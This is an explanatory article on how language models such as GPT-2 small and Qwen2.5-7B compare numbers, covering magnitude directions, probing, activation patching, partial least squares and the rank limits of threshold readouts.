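# How language models compare numbers: the evidence for a magnitude direction and a threshold readout

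## Number comparison inside a language model: the parts and the hypothesis

A language model is a neural network that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers don't program in a rule for comparing numbers, but models trained on ordinary text can name the larger of two numbers, and can finish a sentence about a war that began in 1732 with a later year. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which internal computations produce such behaviour. One hypothesis is that a model represents each number as a position on an internal line, with larger numbers further along, and answers according to whether a position, or the gap between two positions, passes a set value.

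Much of the detailed evidence comes from GPT-2 small, which OpenAI released in 2019, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which Alibaba released in 2024. Anyone can read and change the internal values of both models. They are also small compared with current systems, which is part of their appeal because interpretability experiments often require running a model thousands of times with one part altered.

### Two tasks

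In the year-span task, the prompt supplies a single number. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023), in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, gave GPT-2 small prompts such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and recorded the probability of each two-digit continuation. In this example, any continuation from 33 to 99 is acceptable. They varied the start year and chose the noun from a list of 120 things that have a duration, such as a dynasty or a pilgrimage. Because each prompt has many right answers, they used the total probability on years after the start year minus the total on all other years, rather than a count of correct answers. This score can range from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averaged 0.817 over 10,000 prompts.

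In the maximum task, a model must complete a sentence with the larger of two numbers. Hindupur, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Don't Manipulate Manifolds*, gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct one solved example ("The maximum of 12 and 4 is 12") followed by an unfinished sentence of the same form with two new numbers. The model answered correctly for all 8,010 ordered pairs of distinct two-digit numbers, including close pairs such as 49 and 50.

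The tasks look similar but make different demands, so a mechanism that solves one won't necessarily solve the other. In the year span task, the model has to compare one number with every candidate answer at once, and the candidates don't appear in the text. In the maximum task, both numbers are in the text, but the model has to identify the larger one and then write out its digits.

### One prompt on its way through the model

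The model first cuts the war prompt into tokens, the units of text it works with. GPT-2 keeps frequent strings whole and breaks up rarer ones, so 1732 becomes two tokens, 17 and 32, while 1700 is a single token. Hanna and colleagues therefore left out years like 1700, which never appear as 17 followed by 00 in normal text. Qwen2.5 splits every number into digits, so 60 becomes 6 and 0. Information in these models flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so the whole of 60 is first available at the position of the 0. In a maximum prompt, both numbers are first available together at the last digit of the second number.

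Each token enters the model as a vector, a long list of numbers, and every layer adds its output to the vector at each position. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running sum the residual stream and describes it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself. What one layer writes stays there until another layer removes it. In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the vector has 3,584 entries and passes through 28 layers; GPT-2 small has 12 layers.

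A layer has two parts. The first consists of attention heads, which copy information from one token position to another. A head gives each position up to and including the current one a weight, takes the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions, applies a fixed linear map, and adds the result to the vector at the current position. In the war prompt, GPT-2 predicts the end year at the final token, 17. The vector there initially contains no information about the 32 in the start year, so some head has to copy it over.

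The second part, the MLP or feed-forward block, handles one position at a time and can compare only what the heads have already brought there. It consists of neurons, 3,072 per layer in GPT-2 small. In the standard form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, set out, a neuron takes a weighted sum of the entries of the incoming vector *x*, applies a nonlinear function *g*, and writes the result along one fixed output direction:

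*n* = *g*(*x* · *w*_in), and the neuron adds *n* × *w*_out to the residual stream.

Qwen2.5 uses a variant with an extra gate, but each neuron still writes along one fixed direction. The input determines only how strongly it writes.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector at the position of 17 by a matrix that has one column per token in the vocabulary. This gives each possible next token a score, called a logit, and a standard formula turns the logits into probabilities. If the comparison has worked, the tokens 33 to 99 have higher logits on the whole than 00 to 32. Since the residual stream is a sum, a researcher can also multiply the output of one head or neuron by the same matrix to see which tokens' logits it raises or lowers. This method, called the logit lens, is slightly inexact because the model rescales the vector before the last step.

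### Direction, projection and order

Researchers look for numbers along directions rather than in individual entries of the residual stream because those entries have no special status. Elhage and colleagues point out that rotating the whole space, together with every matrix that reads from it or writes to it, would not change the model's behavior. A direction is a vector *u* of length one. The projection of an activation *x* (the vector at some point in the model) onto *u* is the number *x* · *u*, which measures how far *x* lies along *u*.

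A made-up case with two entries instead of thousands shows what this buys. Let *u* = (0.6, 0.8).

| Number in the prompt | Activation | Projection onto *u* |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | (2, 1) | 2.0 |
| 40 | (1, 5) | 4.6 |
| 90 | (5, 3) | 5.4 |

The projection puts the three numbers in order, although neither entry does so on its own (the first runs 2, 1, 5 and the second 1, 5, 3). An encoding is monotonic if its projection always rises or always falls as the number grows. The spacing can still be uneven. Here the projection moves 2.6 units between 10 and 40 but only 0.8 between 40 and 90, even though the second gap is larger. Spacing that shrinks as numbers grow, as on a logarithmic scale, is called compression. A compressed scale still puts any two numbers in the right order, but large neighbouring numbers may be so close together that a small disturbance swaps them.

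*Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models* (Heinzerling and Inui, 2024) gives a stricter definition. For any three quantities *h* > *i* > *j*, going from *j* to *h* must take a longer step along the direction than going from *j* to *i*, and the activations must differ only by such steps. The toy example fails the second condition because (2, 1) and (1, 5) also differ perpendicular to the direction. Most real activations will fail it too, because they carry information about the rest of the sentence as well as the number.

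### Information that is present and information that is used

Researchers usually look for such a direction with a linear probe, a linear model trained to predict a quantity, such as the start year, from activations and then tested on prompts it has not seen. A good score shows that the activations contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Ferrando and colleagues consider this the basic weakness of probing. It is a real concern in the residual stream because whatever a layer writes there persists by default. Activations at the final position could encode the size of 32, in perfect order with other start years, while the layers that choose the end year use other information.

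To show use, one has to change the activation and watch the answer. Patching replaces part of an activation with the value it takes on another input. To patch along *u* alone, the experimenter moves the activation until its projection matches the other input's and leaves everything else as it was:

*x*′ = *x* + (*x*_source · *u* − *x* · *u*) *u*

Patching the activation for 10 with the table's projection for 90 gives (4.04, 3.72). The patched activation lies at 5.4 along *u*, and its sideways position is unchanged.

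In the maximum task the experiment runs as follows. Hindupur and colleagues run Qwen on the pair (99, 61), store an activation, and patch part of it into a run on (12, 61). If the patch carries the size of the first number and later layers use it, the model should treat the first number as the larger one and answer 12. That answer is false, which is what makes it informative. An answer of 99 might only mean that the patch had pasted in the digits of 99, whereas no such pasting could produce 12. (They pick pairs with different leading digits, so that the first digit the model writes already identifies the number.)

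Interchange intervention accuracy, or IIA, is the share of such patches after which the model gives the answer the hypothesis predicts. If 300 patches out of 400 produce the predicted answer, the IIA is 0.75. Each score applies to one hypothesis tested at one place in the network. Researchers have to propose the hypothesis first, and *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), a paper on whether interpretability methods can single out one explanation, notes that no systematic method exists for choosing which candidate algorithms to test. Even when the IIA is high, another algorithm could therefore predict the same answers.

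The result of a patch can depend on the choice of direction. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with a tiny network that outputs "true" when both of its inputs are 1. Its two hidden units hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees, and it outputs "true" when the two units add up to more than 1.8. If the first unit stood for the first input, patching that unit from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1) should change the output to "true". But the units then add up to only about 1.54, so the output stays "false". When the same network is patched along the directions found by undoing the rotation, every patch gives the predicted output.

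In a real model, nobody knows the rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search (DAS), the method Geiger and colleagues introduced with this example, trains a direction or a subspace of several dimensions so that patching along it changes the model's answers as predicted. Because DAS optimizes for this result, its score is meaningful only on examples it wasn't trained on. When Hindupur and colleagues fitted a direction on 16 examples, it reached an IIA of 1.000 on those examples but 0.688 on new ones. They then used 128 training examples.

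Patching tests whether a direction is sufficient to move the answer, but not whether the model needs it. Erasure tests that by removing the information and checking whether the model still answers correctly. The simplest version subtracts the projection along one direction. A more thorough version, linear erasure, edits the activations so that no linear probe can recover the quantity from them. A model that still answers correctly may never have used the erased information, or may have another way to compute the answer. If it fails, the cause may be the loss of the number, or an edit that pushed the activations outside their normal range.

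### The hypothesis as four claims

With these terms, the idea of an internal number line comes apart into four claims.

The ordering claim is that numbers lie in order along some direction in activation space, the magnitude direction. A probe can establish it.

The use claim is that the model's answer depends on the position along that direction. Testing it requires an intervention, because numbers could be ordered along the direction without the model using that order to compare them. The order might be left over from how numbers occur in text, or it might serve some other task.

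The one-dimension claim is that a single direction per number is enough, so changing one projection can change the outcome of the comparison, whatever else the activation contains. The model could use the magnitude direction even if this claim were false. For example, moving a number along its magnitude direction might flip comparisons between numbers that are far apart, such as 20 and 90, while comparisons between close numbers depend on a separate code for the last digit.

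The threshold claim is that the model then compares two numbers by testing the difference between their positions on the line against a single cut-off. In the maximum task, a model with a threshold readout would name the first number if *p*(first) − *p*(second) is above zero, and the second otherwise, where *p* is a number's position on the line. In the year-span task, it would raise the logit of each candidate year that lies beyond the start year. The threshold claim could be false even if the one-dimension claim is true. For example, a model could divide the line into intervals and store a separate answer for each pair of intervals. It would need only the two positions, but it would not compute one difference and test it against one cut-off.

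Four views of number comparison differ on these claims. On the magnitude-direction view, all four claims are true, and the model compares numbers by their positions on the line. On the lookup-table view, which Hanna and colleagues raise as a possibility for GPT-2 small, many neurons together store a memorised table of which years come after which, so any order among the activations may play no part in the comparison. The third view is that one dimension is too few, because the model stores a number as a point on a curve, such as a helix, or as separate codes for its digits. On the piecewise view, which Hindupur and colleagues defend for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model does use one direction per number, but different neurons compare the numbers over different ranges and later neurons combine the partial results.

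## What a single direction can and cannot compute

How far positions on a line can settle a comparison is partly a matter of arithmetic, which one can work out before looking inside any model. The answer differs between the maximum task, where a single difference is enough, and the year-span task, where it isn't. (The calculations are this text's own unless a source is named.)

### Two numbers and one difference

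In the maximum task, call the first number *a* and the second *b*. Suppose that by the last digit of *b* the model holds each number along its own direction, so that the relevant part of the activation is

*x* = *v*₁ *f*₁(*a*) + *v*₂ *f*₂(*b*).

Hindupur and colleagues write Qwen's activations in this form. The vectors *v*₁ and *v*₂ have length one, and *f*₁ and *f*₂ are scales, increasing functions that turn a number into a position. A linear readout multiplies *x* by some fixed vector *w*. Let *c* be the cosine of the angle between the two directions, and take *w* = (*v*₁ − *v*₂)/(1 − *c*). Then *w* · *v*₁ = 1 and *w* · *v*₂ = −1, so

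*x* · *w* = *f*₁(*a*) − *f*₂(*b*).

This readout works unless the two directions coincide. If they do, the activation contains only the sum of the two positions, so on a shared scale the pair (20, 90) produces the same activation as (90, 20). If the directions nearly coincide, the readout still works but is more sensitive to noise. The length of *w* is √(2/(1 − *c*)), where *c* is the cosine between the directions, so at a cosine of 0.9 random noise affects the difference about 3.2 times as strongly as when the directions are perpendicular. Qwen's two directions are almost perpendicular.

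If the model encodes both numbers on the same scale *f*, the readout gives *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*). Since *f* is increasing, this difference is positive exactly when *a* is larger, even if *f* is curved.

Curvature in the scale affects the margin between two numbers. Take a logarithmic scale that puts 10 at position 0 and 100 at position 1. The gap between 10 and 11 is 0.041, while the gap between 98 and 99 is 0.0044, about a ninth as large. Noise of around 0.01 in the difference would not change the result of the first comparison but would often reverse the second.

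Even spacing along a single direction also becomes a problem when there are many values to represent. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in a study of how Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model, decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, which requires tracking up to 150 characters per line. With 150 counts on one ray, either the largest activations become enormous or neighbouring counts are too close together to distinguish reliably from noise. The rescaling that models apply to their activations makes this worse by removing much of the difference in length.

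The last step of the line-breaking task is a two-number comparison of the kind above, because the next word fits only if the number of characters remaining, *i*, is at least the word's length, *j*. Gurnee and colleagues averaged activations from late in the model for each value of *i* and each value of *j* from 1 to 15. The averages for the two counts lay in perpendicular subspaces and curved only moderately. When they added the two averages for each pair, a flat boundary separated the pairs in which the word fits from the rest. On real text, the same boundary ranked a place where the line should break above a place where it shouldn't 91% of the time. Some of the remaining error comes from the model's uncertainty about the next word.

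Adding the two codes matters here. An attention head also combines two positions, but by multiplying. It applies a linear map to the vector at each position, then uses the product of the results to set the weight for the earlier token. Gurnee and colleagues point out that if each vector holds its number along one dimension, this is just the product of the two values, which has no natural threshold. On an even scale starting at zero, 40 with 40 gives 1,600, and so does 20 with 80, so the head couldn't tell a tie from a large difference.

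### When the two scales differ

The sign of *f*₁(*a*) − *f*₂(*b*) is reliable only if the two scales have the same shape. Suppose that the model holds *a* on a logarithmic scale and *b* on an evenly spaced one, and that both run from 0 at 10 to 1 at 100:

*f*₁(*a*) = log₁₀(*a*) − 1 and *f*₂(*b*) = (*b* − 10)/90.

For *a* = 32, the position is 0.505. The value of *b* with the same position is 10 + 90 × 0.505, or about 55. The readout therefore incorrectly ranks 32 above any *b* from 33 to 55. The boundary is furthest off near *a* = 39, which has the same position as *b* = 63, and is correct only at the two ends of the range.

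The readout is always right when *a* is larger, because the logarithmic scale never lies below the evenly spaced one. When *b* is larger, the readout is wrong for about 1,390 of the 4,005 pairs of two-digit numbers, or 35%. A probe would still show the values of *a* and *b* in perfect order, each along its own direction.

Raising the threshold on the difference from zero to 0.13 reduces the error. The boundary is then never more than about 12 numbers off, though it is wrong in both directions. Changing the weights on the two positions can improve the fit further. But because one scale is logarithmic and the other is linear, the boundary remains a logarithmic curve, and no choice of weights or threshold turns it into the line *a* = *b*. A linear readout can correct for a difference in size or starting point between the scales, but the model needs a nonlinear step to correct for a difference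 in curvature.

Whether such a mismatch arises depends on how the model copies the first number to the second number's position. An attention head applies a fixed linear map to what it copies, and this map can stretch or shift a scale but cannot bend it. If both numbers start on the same curve, the copy keeps that curve unless the head gives more weight to some numbers than to others.

### One number against a hundred candidates

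The same subtraction does not solve the year-span task. If *s* is the start year and *y* is a candidate end year, both as two digits, a model could set the logit of each candidate to *y* − *s*. Years after *s* would get positive logits and years before it negative ones, but the model would give the same answer whatever the start year.

The reason is that softmax, the formula that turns logits into probabilities, depends only on differences between the logits for one prompt, so adding the same constant to all of them doesn't change the probabilities. Yang, Dai and colleagues (2017) prove in *Breaking the Softmax Bottleneck* that two sets of logits give the same probabilities only if they differ by a constant. In *y* − *s*, the start year is such a constant, so it doesn't affect the relative probabilities of the candidates, and 99 always has the highest probability. That is a valid answer for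 every start year before 99, which is why Hanna and colleagues also measured cutoff sharpness, the probability of the year just after the start year minus that of the year just before it. A model that always answered 99 would score close to zero for almost every start year. GPT-2 small averages 0.060.

The start year has to interact with the candidate for its effect to survive softmax. Suppose the final activation depends on the start year along one direction only, with projection *p*(*s*). The logit of candidate *y* is then

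*p*(*s*) *q*(*y*) + *r*(*y*),

where *q*(*y*) is the effect of the direction on that candidate and *r*(*y*) comes from everything that doesn't depend on the start year. This form is more capable than it looks. With *p*(*s*) = *s*, choose *q* and *r* so that the logit is (*sy* + 10*y* − *y*²/2)/16. Completing the square turns this into −(*y* − *s* − 10)²/32 plus a term in *s* alone, which softmax removes. The probabilities form a bell curve centred ten years after the start year, and the curve moves as the start year moves. For start years well short of 99, about 99% of the probability falls on later years. On Hanna and colleagues' main score that is about 0.98, above GPT-2's average of 0.817.

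A high score on the year-span task is therefore possible with one direction and no nonlinear step. But the bell has a soft edge, with a cutoff sharpness of only about 0.006. A narrower bell would have a sharper edge but cover only a few years, whereas GPT-2's probability stays high for 15 to 20 years after the start year before it falls.

No choice of *q* and *r* produces a sharp step that is flat on both sides. The gap between the logits of 33 and 32 equals *p*(*s*) times one constant, plus another constant, so it changes linearly with the start year's position. For a clean step, the gap must be large when the start year is 32 and zero when it is 31 or 33. But a straight line that is zero at two different positions is zero everywhere, so the gap can't be large at 32.

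### How much of the step a few neurons can hold

Neurons add the missing nonlinearity, but each can only scale a fixed pattern of direct effects on the logits. If neuron *n* has activation *n*(*s*) for start year *s*, its direct effect on the logit of *y*, which excludes effects through later layers, is *n*(*s*) × *q*(*y*), where *q* is now a fixed pattern over the candidates. In a table of these effects with one row per start year and one column per candidate, every row is a multiple of *q*, so the table has rank one. Hanna and colleagues conclude that no neuron in GPT-2 can compute greater-than alone, because the start year changes only the strength of the pattern, while the right answer requires its shape to change. This would hold even if the neuron's input were a perfect one-dimensional magnitude.

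The rank of a larger table is the smallest number of rank-one tables that add up to it. Consider the ideal table for years 00 to 99, with a 1 wherever the candidate is at least the start year and a 0 elsewhere. (The task asks for strictly later years, which moves the boundary by one column.) The diagonal is all ones and every entry on one side of it is 0, so the rank is 100, the highest possible. Softmax helps very little. Its output stays the same when a constant is added to each row, but Yang and colleagues show that this changes the rank by at most one. For example, subtracting 1 from every entry leaves a table of rank 99.

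Rank counts only exact matches, and a model may need just an approximation. The standard way to find the best one is to split the table into rank-one terms in order of size. The sizes are its singular values, and for this table they have an exact formula. *Highly Adaptive Principal Component Regression* (2026), where the same triangle of ones appears in a regression problem, gives the *k*-th value for a table of *N* rows as

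σ_k = 1 / (2 sin((2*k* − 1)π / (4*N* + 2))).

The same formula appears in *Almost Tight Error Bounds on Differentially Private Continual Counting* (2022), which concerns the release of running totals without exposing individual records. For *N* = 100, the values fall from 64.0 to 21.3 and 12.8, and the last is 0.5. Their squares add up to 5,050, the number of ones in the table. The size of the error is therefore easy to calculate for any number of terms, and it makes a few terms look almost sufficient. The jump at the cutoff tells a different story:

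| Terms kept | Share of the table's squared size | Jump between candidates 49 and 50 when the start year is 50 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0.01 |
| 3 | 93% | 0.03 |
| 10 | 98% | 0.10 |
| 50 | 99.7% | 0.50 |
| 100 | 100% | 1.00 |

The patterns in these terms are sine waves, ordered from slowest to fastest. The largest term is a broad slope with no cutoff. It gives late candidates higher values, and the effect is stronger when the start year is early. Each further term adds a faster wave and increases the jump at the cutoff by about 0.01. With ten terms, the entries for candidates 49 and 50 are 0.43 and 0.53, while the exact table has 0 and 1.

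The ten-term table also ripples. For a start year of 50, its values dip to about −0.07 at candidate 40 and rise to about 1.1 at candidate 60. Multiplying all the logits by a larger number would sharpen the step but also enlarge the ripples. Gurnee and colleagues describe a related effect, which they call ringing, in how Claude 3.5 Haiku stores character counts. In a toy version, they compressed points around a circle, each similar only to its neighbours, into five dimensions. The similarities then fell below zero at some distance and rose again further out.

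The share of a comparison table's squared size that a few components capture is a poor guide to whether they explain the comparison. Most of the table's entries are far from the diagonal, where a rough slope works well. The hard cases are close pairs, such as 49 and 50, which make up very little of the table but need almost all the components.

### Building a step from neurons

The simplest common neuron uses the ReLU function, which returns its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. Applied to a position *p*, a ReLU neuron with threshold *t* is silent up to *t* and then rises in a straight line without limit. Two of them make a step. Subtract a neuron with threshold *t* + *h* from a neuron with threshold *t*, and divide by *h*:

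(ReLU(*p* − *t*) − ReLU(*p* − *t* − *h*)) / *h*.

The result is 0 below *t*, increases to 1 at *t* + *h*, and stays at 1 beyond that point because the two rises cancel. A smaller *h* gives a steeper step. GPT-2's neurons use a smoothed version of ReLU, which rounds the corners.

For the maximum task, one such pair is enough, with *f*(*a*) − *f*(*b*) as its input and the step centred on zero. The step has to rise fully between the negative and positive differences closest to zero. On the logarithmic scale above, where 98 and 99 are only 0.0044 apart, this requires a slope of about 113, compared with 45 on an evenly spaced scale. A model could also use several neurons that each cover part of the range, which is how Hindupur and colleagues describe Qwen.

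In the year-span task, the cutoff changes with the start year, so the model needs steps in many places. Suppose for simplicity that the position *p* equals the start year. The logit of candidate 50 should be 1 for start years up to 50 and 0 from 51 on, which is 1 − ReLU(*p* − 50) + ReLU(*p* − 51). For candidate 51, the thresholds are 51 and 52. The neuron with threshold 51 therefore raises the logit of 50 and lowers that of 51. Ninety-nine neurons, with thresholds from 0 to 98, reproduce the ideal table exactly, apart from a constant 1 that softmax removes.

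These neurons all take the same number, *p*, as input, but together they produce a table of rank 99. A one-dimensional input therefore does not imply a one-dimensional computation. Each neuron raises the score of one year and lowers the score of the next, so a researcher who inspected the neurons one at a time would not see anything like greater-than.

With fewer neurons, the cutoff is less precise. If the thresholds are ten years apart, ten neurons are enough, but the row for a start year of 35 is then the average of the rows for 30 and 40. Every candidate from 30 to 39 therefore gets a logit of one half, whether it comes before or after 35. The ten leading neurons in one layer of GPT-2 together also compute greater-than imperfectly.

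Attention heads can combine in a similar way. Claude 3.5 Haiku has several that respond to the number of characters left on a line of text, each most strongly at a different distance from the end. Gurnee and colleagues note that one of these heads, on its own, gives similar outputs for 5 and 17 characters remaining. Each head's output varies almost entirely along one direction, but the sum of three heads traces a two-dimensional curve that separates all the distances.

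We can't tell from the number of neurons involved whether GPT-2 uses a magnitude direction or a lookup table of which years follow which, because either would need dozens of neurons to produce a sharp cutoff. An experiment could distinguish them by changing the activation's projection onto the magnitude direction from its value for 32 to its value for 60, and leaving everything else the same. The cutoff should move to 60 if the neurons all read that projection, and stay at 32 if they identify the start year from other parts of the activation.

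## The view that models read comparisons off a magnitude direction

The magnitude-direction view is the simplest of the four. Much of the evidence for it comes from facts that a model recalls rather than from numbers in the prompt. For example, the question "In what year was Karl Popper born?" contains no digits. If the activations for different people line up by birth year on questions like this, the order can't come from digits in the prompt, though it could come from the digits of the answer the model is preparing.

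Heinzerling and Inui looked for such an order in four models with 7 or 13 billion parameters. They used six properties from Wikidata, a public database of facts: birth year, death year, population, elevation, latitude and longitude. For each property, they asked each model about 1,000 well-known people or places and stored the activation at the last token of the name, about 30% of the way through the layers. They then tried to predict the model's answer from the activation. They used the model's answer rather than the true value because a position on an internal line should match the answer the model gives, even when that answer is wrong.

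### Partial least squares

An activation in Llama 2 13B, the largest of the four models, has 5,120 entries. With only 1,000 examples, ordinary regression could fit any list of answers perfectly, even a random one. Heinzerling and Inui instead used partial least squares (PLS), which builds its prediction from a small number of directions, or components. For a single property it works as follows:

1. Subtract the average activation from every activation, and the average answer from every answer.
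2. Compute the covariance of each entry with the answers, which measures how strongly the two rise and fall together. The list of covariances, scaled to length one, is the first component. No other direction of length one has a projection that covaries more with the answers.
3. Project the activations onto this component and fit a straight line from the projections to the answers.
4. Remove everything the projection predicts from both the activations and the answers. Repeat steps 2 and 3 on the remainder to get the next component.

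The made-up activations from earlier, (2, 1) for the number 10, (1, 5) for 40 and (5, 3) for 90, show why the covariance step matters. Principal component analysis, a common alternative, finds the direction along which the activations vary most, without using the numbers. Here that direction is (0.76, −0.65). The first PLS component is instead (0.92, 0.40).

| Number | Projection onto the direction of greatest variance | Projection onto the first PLS component | Number predicted from the PLS component |
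|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.88 | 2.23 | 17 |
| 40 | −2.47 | 2.93 | 31 |
| 90 | 1.88 | 5.78 | 92 |

The direction of greatest variance puts 40 below 10, while the PLS component gets the order right. The direction (0.6, 0.8) in the earlier example also gives the correct order, but with quite different spacing. Many directions can preserve the same order, so finding one doesn't identify which direction a model reads, if it reads any.

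A second component would fit these three numbers exactly, but it would do the same for almost any other three. Heinzerling and Inui therefore repeated their fits with shuffled answers, and again with random vectors in place of the activations. Neither control produced a useful prediction.

Heinzerling and Inui measured how well the real activations predicted each quantity using *R*², which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for always guessing the average. For Llama 2 13B, it was 0.91 for birth year, 0.84 for death year, 0.82 for latitude, and 0.79 for both longitude and population. Elevation was much worse, at 0.43. The other models mostly had lower scores. Falcon 7B, the weakest, reached 0.75 for birth year and 0.61 for death year.

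Two to six components were enough to reach 95% of the best fit in every case, and two or three were enough for 80%. One component was too few, reaching only 50% to 60% of the best fit for birth years in Llama 2 13B (an *R*² of about 0.5). Heinzerling and Inui list this as a limitation of their work, since a year needs only one dimension.

The number of components is weaker evidence against a single line than it seems, because a PLS model predicts the birth year by adding up weighted projections, and that sum is a projection onto one combined direction, however many components it includes. The number of components therefore reflects how quickly PLS finds this direction as well as how the language model stores the year. Heinzerling and Inui edited the components one at a time, so their experiments don't show what happens when the language model's activation moves along the combined direction.

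### Moving a recalled answer

Under Heinzerling and Inui's strict definition of a monotonic representation, the activations for different years may differ only by steps along one direction. They tested a consequence of this definition rather than testing the activations directly. For each property, they took 100 new people or places, added multiples of a component to the activation, and asked the model the usual question. If the component encodes the number, larger additions should produce larger answers.

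They tried 80 edit sizes, over a range set by where activations normally fall along the component. Each edit covered five neighbouring layers and up to four tokens around the end of the name, because later layers can partly undo a change made in one place. They scored the result by Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when a larger edit always produces a larger answer.

The correlation was 0.84 for birth year and 0.88 for elevation, but only 0.65 for population and 0.55 for longitude. Longitude jumps from 180 to −180 degrees, so no straight line can represent all of it. Edits to one property also shifted answers about others, so a "birth-year direction" may not be specific to birth years. PLS predicted elevation worse than any other property, yet the edits shifted answers about elevation more consistently than answers about birth year. How well a direction predicts an answer is evidently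 a poor guide to how well it controls that answer. The same mismatch appeared within a single property. For Karl Popper, the fifth component had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's answers, against 0.91 for the first.

A rank correlation ignores the size of the change. An edit meant to move someone from the 1920s to the 1980s would contribute just as much to the score if the answer moved only to 1931. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, also measured the size of the change. They gave Llama 2 7B prompts about 8,000 people born between 1900 and 1999. Each prompt ended in "was born in 19", so the next digit was the decade of birth. They then replaced one person's projection along a chosen direction with another person's, and checked how close the predicted decade came to the second person's.

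Without any edit, the mean squared error was 13.7, which corresponds to a typical miss of 3.7 decades. Everything then depended on how they chose the direction:

| Direction | Mean squared error after the swap | Typical miss, in decades |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary least-squares regression | 13.7 | 3.7 |
| Ridge regression | 7.1 | 2.7 |
| Distributed alignment search | 6.4 | 2.5 |

The ordinary regression direction predicted birth years best on the data Emneby and colleagues fitted it to, yet swapping along it had no effect. They explain this using the principal directions of the activations, those along which the activations vary independently. Ordinary regression weights each direction by its covariance with birth year divided by its variance. The activations barely vary along thousands of these directions. In a finite sample, each will have a small accidental covariance with birth year,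 and dividing by a tiny variance turns it into a large weight. Ridge regression adds a constant to the variance before dividing, which keeps these weights small.

As the constant in ridge regression grows, the variance matters less and the weights become proportional to the covariances alone, which makes them the first PLS component, apart from any rescaling of the entries. This component is therefore robust to noise, but probably not the best direction for moving an answer. Emneby and colleagues found that swaps worked better as the constant grew, up to a point, and then got worse. Experiments that edit only the first PLS component may therefore underestimate how much a single direction can affect the answer.

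Emneby and colleagues' best ridge direction lay only 26 degrees from the one they found by distributed alignment search, which they trained only to change the model's answer. Two random directions in this 4,096-dimensional space would be almost perpendicular. Although they chose the ridge constant by how well the swaps worked, they had only about a dozen candidates, and each came from a regression on birth years alone. Once noise is under control, the direction that best reveals the birth year is close to the one that best changes the answer. This is good evidence that the model uses the order of the birth years and doesn't merely contain it.

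The result gives less support to the claim that one dimension is enough. Even with the direction trained for this purpose, the answers typically missed by two and a half decades on the same people used for training. Either other dimensions were still keeping the answer near the original person's decade, or the later layers read the year in a way that a linear swap doesn't fully control.

### From one year to a comparison of two

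Comparing two years is a different task from recalling one, and Heinzerling and Inui left open whether a model answers "Who was born earlier, Albert Einstein or Karl Popper?" from the two men's positions along a birth-year direction. El-Shangiti, Hiraoka and colleagues (2025) tested this in *The Geometry of Numerical Reasoning* with questions such as "Was Cristiano born before Messi?", and report that their result holds in three models.

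They began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, another model from Meta. They asked it for individual birth years, death years and latitudes, dropped every person or place it got wrong, and built 5,000 yes-or-no questions about pairs of the rest. With the best of ten wordings, the model answered 75.6% of the birth questions correctly, 74.8% of the death questions and 56% of the latitude questions, where guessing would give about 50%.

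These scores are low for a model that had just given both values correctly, and they depended heavily on the wording. For death years, the model scored within one percentage point of 50% on five of the ten wordings. A model can therefore have both numbers available and still fail to compare them, so the magnitude-direction view can at best describe what happens when the model does compare them.

For the internal experiments, El-Shangiti and colleagues kept only the questions the model answered correctly. They fitted a five-component PLS model to the activations at the last token of each name, and it predicted all three properties with an *R*² above 0.8. They then edited the second name and left the first alone. If *h* is the activation at the last token of "Messi" and *v* is the first PLS component, the edit is

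*h*′ = *h* + *α* *v* / ‖*v*‖,

where *α* sets the size of the push. Suppose the push makes Messi's encoded birth year later. Cristiano Ronaldo was born in 1985 and Messi in 1987, so the correct answer is already yes and should stay yes. If the names are the other way round, the correct answer is no, and a large enough push should turn it into yes.

El-Shangiti and colleagues measured how often the edit at each layer changed the answer, and compared this with an edit along a random direction. For birth and death years, edits along the PLS direction changed clearly more answers than random ones. The effect appeared only in about the first half of the layers and then fell to zero. This fits a model that copies the year from the name's position to later tokens early on, after which editing the name's position has no effect.

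The result is persuasive because the direction came from a regression on years, which used no information about the yes-or-no answers. If the model compared people in some other way, there would be no obvious reason for this direction to matter more than another. The latitude result somewhat supports this too. The model could barely compare latitudes, and the PLS direction had about the same effect there as the random one, as expected if the model wasn't using the encoded latitudes to choose its answers.

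### Whether the answers flip the right way

The weakness is that the measure counts a change from yes to no the same as a change from no to yes. Consider a set of 100 questions of the form "Was A born before B?", half with the answer yes. If an edit makes B's birth year a century later, the magnitude-direction view predicts that all 50 no answers become yes and the 50 yes answers stay the same, which makes 50 flips. If the edit instead confused the model so that it answered at random, about 25 answers would flip in each direction, which also makes about 50 flips.

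A count of each kind of flip would distinguish these cases, but El-Shangiti and colleagues don't give one. Their random-direction control helps only partly. Activations in Llama-3-8B-Instruct have 4,096 entries, so the cosine between a random direction and any given one is typically about 0.016, and a random push barely moves the activation along anything the model represents. The control shows that not every push changes answers, but a stricter one would push along a direction for an unrelated fact about the person, such as nationality.

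El-Shangiti and colleagues write that their results depend heavily on the edit size, *α*, and that they did not fully explore how. A large edit can move an activation well beyond the position of any real person, where a change in the answer is weak evidence of how the model normally compares numbers. Emneby and colleagues avoided this problem by swapping in another person's projection, so each new value along the direction is one that some real person has.

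Other work does check whether the output changes in the expected direction, though not always in comparisons. *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly* (2024) tested this in arithmetic by pushing activations towards a larger result while the model wrote its answer. The output changed as expected in up to 73% of cases, when the push covered layers 14 to 19.

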